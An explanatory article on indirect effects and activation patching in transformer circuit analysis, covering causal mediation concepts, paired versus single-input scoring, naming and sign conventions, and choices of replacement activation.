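# Indirect effects as a measure of node and edge importance in transformer circuits

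## Components, connections and interventions in a transformer

An indirect effect measures how much a network's output changes when a researcher overwrites what one part of the network computed and lets everything after that part run. Researchers use indirect effects to find the few parts of a large model that produce a given behaviour, such as choosing "is" after a singular noun. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. The models studied are transformers, the architecture behind current large language models.

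### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, and a last matrix converts the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits at a position and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities.

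*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer in terms that much later work adopted. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream. A layer "reads" the stream by taking a linear projection of it as input, and "writes" by adding its output back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and all layer outputs so far. A late layer can therefore use what an early layer wrote even if no layer in between used it, because the early layer's output is still in the sum. In Pythia-70M, a small model that interpretability researchers often use, the stream has 512 dimensions and passes through 6 layers. In Gemma-2-2B, it has 2,304 dimensions and passes through 26 layers.

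Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for every token up to and including the current one, takes the weighted sum of "value" vectors from those positions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. It computes the weights by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each of those positions. In "The girls that the teacher sees", the next verb has to agree with "girls", four words back, and only attention can carry the plural from "girls" to the last position. An MLP layer handles each position separately, passing the vector through a wide row of nonlinear units (neurons) and then back to its original size.

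In standard presentations of attention, the layer joins the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate outputs, which justifies treating a single head as a component with its own effect.

The additive account leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it. The scale depends on the whole vector, so what a later layer receives from one head depends slightly on everything else in the stream. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a model that also normalises the output of each attention and MLP layer, so even a head's contribution to the stream depends on the other heads in its layer. The additive account describes the contents of the stream exactly, but it only approximates how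 individual contributions affect later layers.

### Parallel and sequential blocks

One attention layer and one MLP layer together form a block, and models differ in how they wire the two. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2 the wiring is sequential. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it in two steps, here without the layer and token indices:

x_mid = x + Σ_h attn_h(x)

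x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x is the stream as it enters the block and the sum runs over the heads h. The MLP reads x_mid, which already contains what the heads have just written. In the Pythia models the second line becomes

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x)

so that attention and MLP read the same vector, and the block adds both outputs at the end. This is the parallel form.

The parallel form is used for speed. When a layer is spread over several chips, each addition to the stream requires a round of communication, and computing attention and MLP in parallel removes one of these rounds. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an earlier open model with the same design, cites a 15% gain in throughput observed in a previous codebase. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used the parallel form at all model sizes for consistency, although the usual advice is against it for models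 under 6 billion parameters. They found that their models still matched others of equal size.

Influence can take four routes through a sequential block: directly along the residual stream, through attention, through the MLP, or through attention and then the MLP. A parallel block lacks the last route because a layer's attention heads cannot affect the MLP in the same layer. A tracing method developed on Pythia, which uses parallel blocks, may therefore miss the attention-to-MLP route when applied to Gemma 2, which uses sequential blocks.

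### From a forward pass to a graph

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Researchers represent it as a graph. The nodes are the components whose activations (the values they take on a given input) researchers might want to replace. An edge runs from one node to a later node that directly receives its output. The graph has no cycles because information flows only forward.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two choices involved in representing a transformer as a graph. The first is granularity. A node can be a whole MLP layer, an attention head, a head's query, key or value input, or a single neuron, and token positions can have separate nodes or share them. The second is which edges to draw, since different sets of edges can be faithful to what the model computes. Edges usually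 follow from the residual stream. An early head's output stays in the sum that later layers read, so the head counts as having an edge to every later head and MLP layer. The model's code contains no such connections and only adds each output to one vector. The choice of nodes and edges also determines which effects count as direct. If B has edges to A and to the output, and A has an edge to the output, then B affects the output both directly and through A. If A is not included as a node, B's whole effect counts as direct.

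Even a small model has a dense graph. Pythia-70M has 6 layers, each with 8 heads and an MLP, for a total of 48 heads and 6 MLPs. With the embedding and output included as nodes, its parallel wiring permits 1,324 edges. Sequential blocks would add 48 more, one from each head to the MLP in its own layer. Giving each head separate query, key and value inputs raises the 1,324 to 3,580. Conmy and colleagues report 32,000 edges for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers.

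A circuit is a subgraph of this graph together with a claim about it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states the claim that, for a given task and performance measure, the subgraph is a minimal set of nodes and edges that keeps performance within a margin ε of the full model's when everything outside it is ablated (overwritten with values that carry no information about the particular input). The claim is relative to the task, the measure, the margin and the way someone drew the graph. Researchers then still have to work out what the surviving parts compute.

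Conmy and colleagues give an example of such a subgraph for a task called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with a two-digit number above 17. Their search algorithm, ACDC, kept 68 of the 32,000 edges for this behaviour, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Researchers choose the behaviour and draw the graph only once, so the work is in searching the edges. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement-learning agents to do this search, puts the number of edges in a typical case at tens of thousands. The search needs a score that separates the parts that matter from the rest.

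### Why the score has to be causal

A running example makes the problem concrete. It comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The model receives one of two inputs:

x_clean = "The teacher"

x_patch = "The teachers"

and the metric, the single number read off the output, is

m(x) = log P(are | x) − log P(is | x)

A model that has learned English agreement gives "is" the higher probability after "The teacher", so m is negative there, and positive after "The teachers". If the probabilities on the clean input were 0.20 for "is" and 0.02 for "are", m would be log 0.1, or about −2.3. m also equals the difference between the two logits, because the normalising sum is the same for both words and cancels. A change that shifts every verb's logit by the same amount therefore does not affect m, which is useful for studying number rather than verbs in general.

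A node whose activation correlates with grammatical number does not necessarily contribute to the preference for "is". Probing looks for such correlations systematically. A researcher trains a small classifier on a layer's activations to see whether it can recover, say, a word's syntactic category or the length of the sentence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and documented many kinds of information present in activations. They also warn that the presence of information does not by itself settle what one may conclude. For example, a neuron can track plural nouns perfectly while no later layer uses it to choose the verb. Such a neuron would pass every correlational test, but deleting it would not change m.

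The size of a node's activation is also a poor guide to its importance. A head can write a very large vector in a direction that neither the later layers nor the final matrix reads. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads work in small subspaces of the residual stream and can easily write to disjoint ones without interacting. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase earlier contributions by writing their negative, so a large write may be gone before any later component reads it. A node can also have the same large activation on both inputs and so contribute nothing to the difference between them. A small activation, meanwhile, can have a large effect if the later layers are sensitive to it.

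None of these cases provides evidence of what would have happened to the output if the node had taken a different value. A researcher with access to the model can find out by changing the value and running the rest of the network.

### Writing down an intervention

The notation for this comes from the statistics of cause and effect. If a is a node and a′ some value, then

m(x | do(a = a′))

stands for the metric on input x when someone sets a to a′ by hand in the middle of the forward pass. Whatever does not depend on a keeps the value it has on x. Whatever does depend on a gets recomputed from the new value.

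Intervening with do(a = a′) differs from conditioning on a = a′, which means selecting the inputs on which a happens to take that value and measuring the metric m on them. Suppose a is a neuron that fires on plural nouns. The inputs on which it fires are mostly sentences with plural nouns, and many other activations also differ in those sentences, so we can learn little about this neuron's effect from a high m. Under do(a = a′), the input is still "The teacher" and the other activations at the same depth keep the values they had for the singular noun, so any change in m is caused by the change to this neuron.

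The natural choice for a′ is a_patch, the value the node takes when the model runs on "The teachers". The model then runs on "The teacher" with a overwritten by a_patch, which gives m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)). Subtracting the unaltered m(x_clean) gives the indirect effect. If the node helps carry the information that the noun is plural, m rises from its negative value towards its positive value on "The teachers".

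This pair of inputs is convenient because information about the subject's number does not have to move between positions. A transformer of this type attends only to the current and earlier positions, so every activation at "The" is identical in the two runs, and patching a node there has no effect. The runs first differ at the noun, which is also the position from which the model predicts the verb. In "The girls that the teacher sees", the information does have to move, and a study of that sentence has to follow it from one position to another through the attention heads.

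### Sparse autoencoders and their error terms

Heads and neurons are easy to intervene on, but they make poor units of explanation. A single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, so a large effect for neuron 212, say, does not tell a researcher what the model was using. Marks and colleagues work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite the activation vector x at one place in the model as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

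x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a fixed unit vector, called a feature. The coefficient f_i(x) is zero or positive and measures how active that feature is on the current input, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce. Training penalises both the size of the error and the sum of the coefficients, and the second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. For Pythia-70M, the dictionary at each site has 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions of x. In the residual-stream SAEs, an average of 54 to 108 features are active on a token, depending on the layer. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

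The error ε is large enough to matter. Depending on the layer, the Pythia SAEs explain between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations they reconstruct. Replacing the stream with its reconstruction and dropping ε raises the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58 across layers, so a graph without the errors would describe a different and worse model.

Marks and colleagues therefore keep ε(x) as a node, like the features. The right-hand side then equals x exactly and the model's output does not change, but a researcher can overwrite each f_i and the error separately. Overwriting one feature moves x only along that feature's direction. If a plural-noun feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", patching the second value into the run on "The teacher" adds 4v_i to x and leaves the other features and the error at their clean values.

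When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes from their circuits, this badly disrupted the model, and no circuit size restored full performance. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. This is roughly as expected, because removing an error in the stream loses part of everything written to it so far, while removing an error at an MLP output loses part of only one layer's contribution.

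However, nobody can say what an error node means, and in Pythia-70M each one is a vector of 512 numbers, whereas a feature is a single number. A circuit that relies on error nodes therefore shows where a behaviour is computed but explains little of it. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Marks and colleagues observed that circuits built with better SAEs attributed less of the total effect to errors, and suggested that this share could be a measure of SAE quality.

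Applying SAEs to the residual stream also changes the graph. Conmy and colleagues treat the stream only as the source of edges between heads and MLP layers, whereas Marks and colleagues give the stream after each layer its own feature and error nodes. A plural feature in the stream at one layer can then influence a feature in the stream at the next layer directly, because its contribution stays in the residual sum, and also through the attention heads and MLP in between.

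## The indirect effect of one component (1992 to 2020)

Indirect effects come from mediation analysis, which is used to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, give a typical example of a trial in which all the smokers in one group quit while those in the other continue. After a year, high blood pressure is less common among the quitters, and after two years they have had fewer heart attacks. Quitting might protect the heart by keeping blood pressure down, but it might also work in other ways, and a doctor would like to know how much of the benefit does not depend on blood pressure.

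### Direct and indirect effects in statistics

The usual way to separate indirect from direct effects was to adjust for the mediator. If the mediator is blood pressure, this roughly means comparing people with the same blood pressure and attributing the remaining difference to other causal paths. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that this can give a biased answer. They instead defined the effects using the outcomes that the same person would have under different conditions, including conditions that never occur together.

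Let Y(x, z) be a person's outcome if someone set the treatment to x (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) and the mediator to z. Let Z(x) be the value the mediator takes by itself under treatment x. The total effect of the treatment on this person is then

TE = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

Robins and Greenland split it with the help of a third outcome, Y(1, Z(0)), in which the person receives the treatment but the mediator keeps its untreated value:

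pure direct effect = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))

total indirect effect = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0))

These two effects always add up to the total effect, because the third outcome cancels. In the smoking trial, the pure direct effect is the difference between a person's outcome if they quit but their blood pressure stayed where smoking would have put it, and their outcome if they kept smoking. Averaging over everyone in the trial gives the effect for the population.

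The computer scientist Judea Pearl adopted the direct effect under a new name, the natural direct effect (NDE), but he had trouble with the indirect one. A researcher can block the route through a mediator by holding the mediator still. No variable can be held still to block the direct route, and in a book of 2000 Pearl had treated indirect effects as having no operational meaning. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, found a way around this. In his example a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease. To find the effect that passes through the aspirin, withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin he would have taken had he been on it:

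natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

Whatever changes in the patient's condition is then due to the extra aspirin, since he never receives the drug.

Pearl distinguished these natural effects from the controlled direct effect, in which the researcher sets the mediator to the same value for everyone, such as one tablet a day. The controlled direct effect depends on the chosen value, and there is no corresponding controlled indirect effect.

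Unlike the effects in Robins and Greenland's split, Pearl's NDE and NIE need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too. Yet the drug cures him, so the total effect is 1. The total indirect effect is also 1, because taking the aspirin away from the treated patient removes the whole benefit. In a linear model, NDE + NIE = TE.

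Nobody can observe Y(1, Z(0)) in a real patient, because the only way to learn how much aspirin he takes without the drug is to withhold the drug. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person spends time both on and off the treatment, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Pearl gave conditions under which data would suffice, but Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that these conditions include an assumption no randomised experiment could test, even in principle. This problem does not arise in a neural network, because a researcher can run the same model on the same input as often as necessary and set any activation to any value.

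### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used causal mediation analysis to study which components carry gender bias in GPT-2. They treated an edit to the text as the treatment and a component of the model as the mediator. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigns "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. Their metric y is the probability of the anti-stereotypical word divided by that of the stereotypical one, here 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. An unbiased model would score 1. They then replaced "nurse" with "man", which raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%, so y rose to 13.1.

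They measured effects as proportional changes. Writing y(man, z_nurse) for the metric when the text contains "man" but the component z keeps its value from the "nurse" text, the three effects are

TE = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

NDE = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

NIE = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse) − 1

each averaged over many prompts. For this one prompt the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The log-probability difference used in the "teacher" example would put the same change at about 4.5, so effects from this study are not comparable in size with later ones.

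For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from two existing tests of gender bias, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the two possible continuations are "was caring", which fits the stereotype of a nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he". The mediator was the head's attention weights rather than its output. These weights measure how strongly the head attends from the pronoun to each earlier word. The researchers copied them from the "he" run into the "she" run.

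In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects on Winobias than the rest. When the researchers added heads one at a time, always taking the one that raised the joint effect most, ten heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. The first six heads added were in layers 4 and 5. One of the strongest heads attended from the pronoun directly to the stereotypical candidate, and an earlier visual inspection had linked this head to working out what pronouns refer to. In a model with random weights, the effects were not concentrated in a few heads.

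The other 134 heads also contribute. Many heads reduced the effect, so ten heads with strong positive effects can match the effect of all 144 while the positive and negative contributions of the rest cancel out. Vig and colleagues also selected the sentences by total effect, dropping those with a negative effect and the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

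The neuron experiments used 17 templates such as "The nurse said that", filled with 169 professions. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of the residual stream at the profession word after a given layer, not a nonlinear unit inside an MLP. Changing about 4% of these neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of the selected neurons came from the embedding and the first layer. This is partly because the two prompts differ only at the profession word, so overwriting the entire embedding there is the same as changing the word and must produce the whole effect.

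The indirect effects of individual attention heads summed to nearly their joint effect, while those of individual neurons summed to far less. For heads, the sum was within 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect, depending on the model. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3. In the largest GPT-2, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons act synergistically, but some of the gap could come from the metric. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio y by 1.6 regardless of the others, each would have an effect of 0.6 and the sum would be 6, but together they would multiply y by about 110, a joint effect of about 109. If effects were measured as changes in the logarithm of y, the ten effects would sum exactly to the joint effect.

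Vig and colleagues also checked whether direct and indirect effects sum to the total, which nothing guarantees in a model this nonlinear. For heads in GPT-2 they nearly did, both for the strongest heads individually and for all heads together. The sum is exact if

y(he) − y(he, z_she) = y(she, z_he) − y(she)

where he and she stand for the two versions of the sentence. The left side is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect and the right side is Pearl's natural indirect effect, both before division by the baseline y(she). Across all heads and Winobias sentences, a straight line fitted to the two sides had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two quantities therefore agreed well on average, but about a fifth of the variation between individual cases remained unexplained. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, attribute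 the agreement to the small edit, a single pronoun, which leaves little room for the interaction between a head and the rest of the model that would drive the two apart.

Effects were also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. In BERT-large, which fills in missing words, the researchers found this concentration with some methods of scoring the candidate phrases but not with others. They suspected that the scoring was the cause, because such models have no single obvious way to assign a probability to a phrase of several words.

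### The node formula

Later work kept the intervention and mostly replaced the ratio with a plain difference. Marks and colleagues write the indirect effect of a node a as

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

This is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the clean input as "no drug" and the patch input as "drug". Computing it takes three forward passes: one on x_patch to store the value of a, one on x_clean to record m, and another on x_clean with a overwritten by the stored value. The first two passes can be reused for every node, but each node needs its own third pass.

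If a is the output of a head in layer 3, the input, the earlier layers, the other heads in layer 3 and all earlier token positions keep their clean values in the third run. The model recomputes everything downstream of a, including the attention weights of later heads and the normalisation before each later layer. The layer 3 MLP is downstream of a in GPT-2, where it runs after attention, but not in Pythia, where the two run in parallel.

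A small example with three variables makes the bookkeeping visible. Let

a = x

b = 3a + x

m = 2a + b

with x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the patch input. Here a and b stand for an early and a late component, and m is the metric. The clean run gives a = 1, b = 4 and m = 6, and on the patch input all three are 0.

| Intervention on the clean run | a | b | m | Change in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
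| None | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Set a to 0, recompute b | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Set a to 0, hold b at 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Set x to 0, hold a at 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Set x to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The indirect effect of a is −5. When a drops to 0, b falls from 4 to 1, because it loses the 3 that came from a and keeps the 1 that came straight from x. If b is held at its clean value of 4, only the term 2a changes, which gives a direct effect of −2. The remaining −3 passes through b. A researcher who holds later nodes at their clean values, whether on purpose or through an error in the code, therefore measures a direct effect instead of an indirect one. A researcher can also measure the effect along a single edge by choosing which later nodes to hold, as work from 2022 onwards does.

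The word "direct" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. For Pearl and for Vig and colleagues, the direct effect is the part of the input's influence that avoids a. In the example it is −1, found by setting x to 0 while holding a at 1. Adding the indirect effect of −5 gives the total effect of −6, as it must in a linear model. The direct effect of −2, by contrast, is the part of a's influence that avoids b. The −5 is called indirect because the input acts through a, even though part of that effect goes from a to the output without passing through b.

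The indirect effects of different nodes don't necessarily add up to the total effect. In the example, a has an effect of −5 and b has an effect of −4, which sum to −9, but changing the input moves m by only −6. The difference arises because the −3 that travels from a through b is included in both effects. This happens even though every step is linear, and transformers have long chains of nodes that pass effects on in this way. If three heads in a row pass on the same piece of information and nothing else carries it, each can receive the full effect as its score. A high score therefore means that changing the node alone changes the output, but it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour is left for other nodes to explain.

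### Noising and denoising

The node formula starts from a clean run and inserts a value from the patch input, also called the corrupted input. Researchers call this noising. Denoising starts from a run on the patch input and restores one node to its clean value. If the clean input is "The teacher" and the patch input is "The teachers", noising a plural feature gives it its "teachers" value while the model reads "The teacher", and denoising gives it its "teacher" value while the model reads "The teachers". According to Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, noising is now the default for measuring the importance of components.

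The word "corrupted" is somewhat misleading for pairs like this, because "The teachers" is a good phrase too. If a researcher swapped the labels of the two inputs, every noising experiment would become a denoising one.

In the small example, the two operations change m by the same amount, 5, because the model is linear. Noising a lowers m from 6 to 1. Denoising a means starting from x = 0 and setting a to 1, which gives b = 3 and raises m from 0 to 5. The two effects can also differ greatly, as they do for Pearl's patient. If "on the drug, with aspirin" is the clean condition, noising the aspirin removes the whole cure, while denoising it, by giving aspirin to the untreated patient, restores none of it. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) interprets noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. By that interpretation, aspirin is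 necessary but not sufficient for this patient's recovery.

### Conflicting names and signs

The two operations can give different answers, and readers can't tell from the name alone which one a paper means. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)) the pure indirect effect, while Pearl calls it the natural indirect effect. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (Peña, 2023) uses the two names as synonyms. If the clean input is the treatment and the corrupted input is the baseline, this quantity corresponds to denoising. Both 2026 papers by Vaidyanathan and colleagues assign the inputs this way, but they use "pure indirect effect" for denoising and "natural indirect effect" for noising.

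| Operation | Quantity, with clean as the treatment | VanderWeele's name | Pearl's name | Name in the two 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | m(corrupted input, clean node) − m(corrupted input) | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect | PIE |
| Noising | m(clean input) − m(clean input, corrupted node) | Total indirect effect | Minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | NIE |

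The footnotes meant to clarify this terminology also disagree. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* says that VanderWeele calls the noising quantity the "natural indirect effect", while *Slaying the Hydra* says he calls it the "total indirect effect". The second name matches Robins and Greenland's 1992 definition.

The choice of baseline adds to the confusion. Vig et al. and Marks et al. treat the unaltered input as the baseline and the edited input as the treatment. With this choice, the noising formula is exactly Pearl's natural indirect effect. So a paper that follows Pearl and one that departs from him can both use "NIE" for the same experiment, and the safest way to compare two papers is to check which input the model runs on and where the replacement value comes from.

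Papers also differ in the sign they give an effect. Marks and colleagues subtract the clean metric from the patched one, so the effect of a in the small example is −5. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues subtract the patched metric from the clean one for noising, which gives 5. The sign also depends on the direction of the metric. In the "teacher" example, m is higher when the model favours the answer that fits the patch input, so a node that carries the number of the noun has a positive effect under the first convention. Many other studies subtract the wrong answer from the right one, as judged on the clean input. Reversing both the metric and the subtraction leaves every score's sign unchanged, but reversing only one flips them all, so nodes that support a behaviour appear to oppose it, and vice versa. Marks and colleagues select nodes by the absolute size of their effect, which avoids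 this mistake but puts helpful and harmful nodes in the same circuit.

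## Paired inputs, single inputs and the replacement activation (from 2020)

The size and sign of an indirect effect depend on the value that replaces the original activation. With a pair such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the replacement comes from the second input, so the score only concerns what differs between the two. Some studies have no natural second input. Marks and colleagues faced this when they looked for the features behind a classifier that predicts people's professions from biographies, and again when they studied next-word predictions in ordinary text. There they set the activation to zero instead:

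IE = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

This score concerns the activation's whole presence on x, including the part it would have on any similar input.

### Scoring a difference and scoring a presence

If m is roughly linear in a, changing a to a′ changes m by about g · (a′ − a), where g is the gradient of m with respect to a on the clean input. Substituting the two replacement values gives

paired inputs: IE ≈ g · (a_patch − a_clean)

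single input: IE ≈ −g · a

The single-input estimate is the negative of the gradient times the activation, so an active feature that raises m has a negative score. The table applies both formulas to four SAE features, using invented numbers. As before, m is log P(are) − log P(is), and "The teacher" is the clean input.

| Feature | Activation on "The teacher" | Activation on "The teachers" | Gradient g | Paired score | Single-input score |
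|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Singular noun | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| School | 5 | 5 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| People | 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The plural feature is already at zero on "The teacher", so setting it to zero changes nothing, however strongly it would push the model towards "are" if it were active. Only the paired formula gives it a nonzero score. The singular feature is inactive on "The teachers", so both formulas set it to zero and the scores agree. The school feature is equally active on both phrases, so its paired score is zero, but removing it shifts m by 1. The people feature is active on both phrases and more so on the plural, so patching raises it while zeroing lowers it, and its two scores have opposite signs.

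In practice, most features score zero when inputs are paired. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied an SAE to the residual stream after each layer of Gemma-2-2B, which gave 425,984 features in total. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them had different activations on the two inputs of a pair, and only those could have a nonzero score.

Marks and colleagues found an extreme case of always-present features in Gemma-2-2B. Some features are active mainly on the token that marks the start of every text. They are hard to interpret but can have large indirect effects, and the researchers excluded them when editing the profession classifier. With paired inputs, their indirect effects at that position would be exactly zero, as they would be for every node before the first token where the inputs differ.

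The appropriate formula depends on whether researchers already know what they are looking for. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that would find unintended signals, such as the profession classifier's learned reliance on gender, without anyone naming them in advance. Using a pair of biographies that differed only in gender would have required naming that signal first. For subject-verb agreement, they already knew what they were looking for, and a pair removes everything else from the score.

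### Choosing the second input

The two inputs in a pair also have to differ in the right place. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied this task in GPT-2 small by denoising one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

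When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected only one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, nearly every variant of their method found all three. They attribute this to the two edits tracing different information. The first edit changes which of the two people is the answer, while the second changes the names but keeps their positions. They recommend trying several edits. A head that scores zero with one pair of inputs may still be necessary for the task.

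The second input can also prevent a metric from detecting some heads. In one experiment Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names, after which the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.0005. Restoring heads that work against the correct answer could hardly lower a probability already so close to zero. Scores based on probability therefore missed both known heads of this kind, but scores based on the difference between logits still detected them.

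The two inputs normally need the same number of tokens, because patching copies an activation from one position to the matching position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how language models recover from damaged prompts, limits its patching experiments to replaced words and misspellings because dropped words and added distractors change the length. It also excludes any replacements and misspellings that change the number of tokens.

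A good pair may not exist for some behaviours. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that someone must devise a suitable edit for each new task. They also note that a paired replacement still depends on the original input. Since the two sentences share most of their words, the patched activation can carry information that helps the model with the task, and the score then understates the node's contribution.

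### Zeros, averages, random draws and learned constants

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies on six methodological choices, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions. No two studies matched on all six.

Zero is a natural replacement for an SAE feature, because most features are at zero on most tokens. This reason doesn't apply to the output of a head or an MLP layer. Suppose a head writes 10.5 along some direction on the clean input, 9.5 on the patch input, and 10 on average over the dataset, and the gradient of m along that direction is 0.4. Zeroing the output changes m by −4.2, patching changes it by −0.4, and substituting the average changes it by −0.2. Most of the effect of zeroing comes from removing the constant 10, which later layers may depend on.

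Miller and colleagues explain that replacing an activation with an average, or with one from another input, removes only the information that varies across the dataset. If every sentence in the dataset has the same grammatical form, the replacement preserves what the model computed about that form. This can isolate a narrow task, but the score then depends on which sentences are in the dataset.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model either treats the input as a different one or has to combine signals that never occurred together in training. Patching a node from "The teachers" into the run on "The teacher" does both, since it removes the information that the subject is singular and inserts the false information that it is plural. If a head writes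 −2 for singular and 2 for plural, patching changes its output by 4, while replacing the output with a neutral value of 0 changes it by 2.

To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a′ that minimises the average over x of L(M(x | do(a = a′)), M(x))

Here M(x) is the full model's prediction and L is the loss, which measures how far the altered prediction is from M(x). Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the average activation. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's loss is the average of its constants' losses.

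They then compared six replacement activations for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The second sentence in each pair had random names.

| Replacement | Value put in | Rank correlation with the paired score | Loss from the best constant as a share of this method's loss, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over the task's inputs | 0.825 | 33.0% |
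| Resample | Value on a randomly drawn input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over the second inputs | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | a* | 0.907 | 100% |
| Paired | Value on the matching second input | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, replacing the activation with zero caused about nine times as much loss as replacing it with the best constant, and using the average caused about three times as much. All three replacements contain equally little information about the particular input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss to spoofing. The best constant also gave the ranking of components closest to the paired method's, but this similarity on one task doesn't show that either ranking is correct. The loss measures only how far the output moves from the model's original prediction, so it cannot show whether a component made the model more or less likely to predict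 the correct name.

### Activations the model never produces

A node's average activation may be a value that the node never takes. Suppose again that a head writes −2 after singular nouns and 2 after plural nouns, and that a later neuron responds to the size of this signal but not its sign. The neuron receives a signal of size 2 on every real input. The head's average over a balanced dataset is 0, so mean ablation switches off the neuron, even though the neuron does not distinguish singular from plural. Replacing the head's activation with one from another input would leave the neuron unaffected.

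Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task may send unfamiliar input to later components that do matter, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). In the paper's experiments, circuits needed more components to keep performing well under zero ablation.

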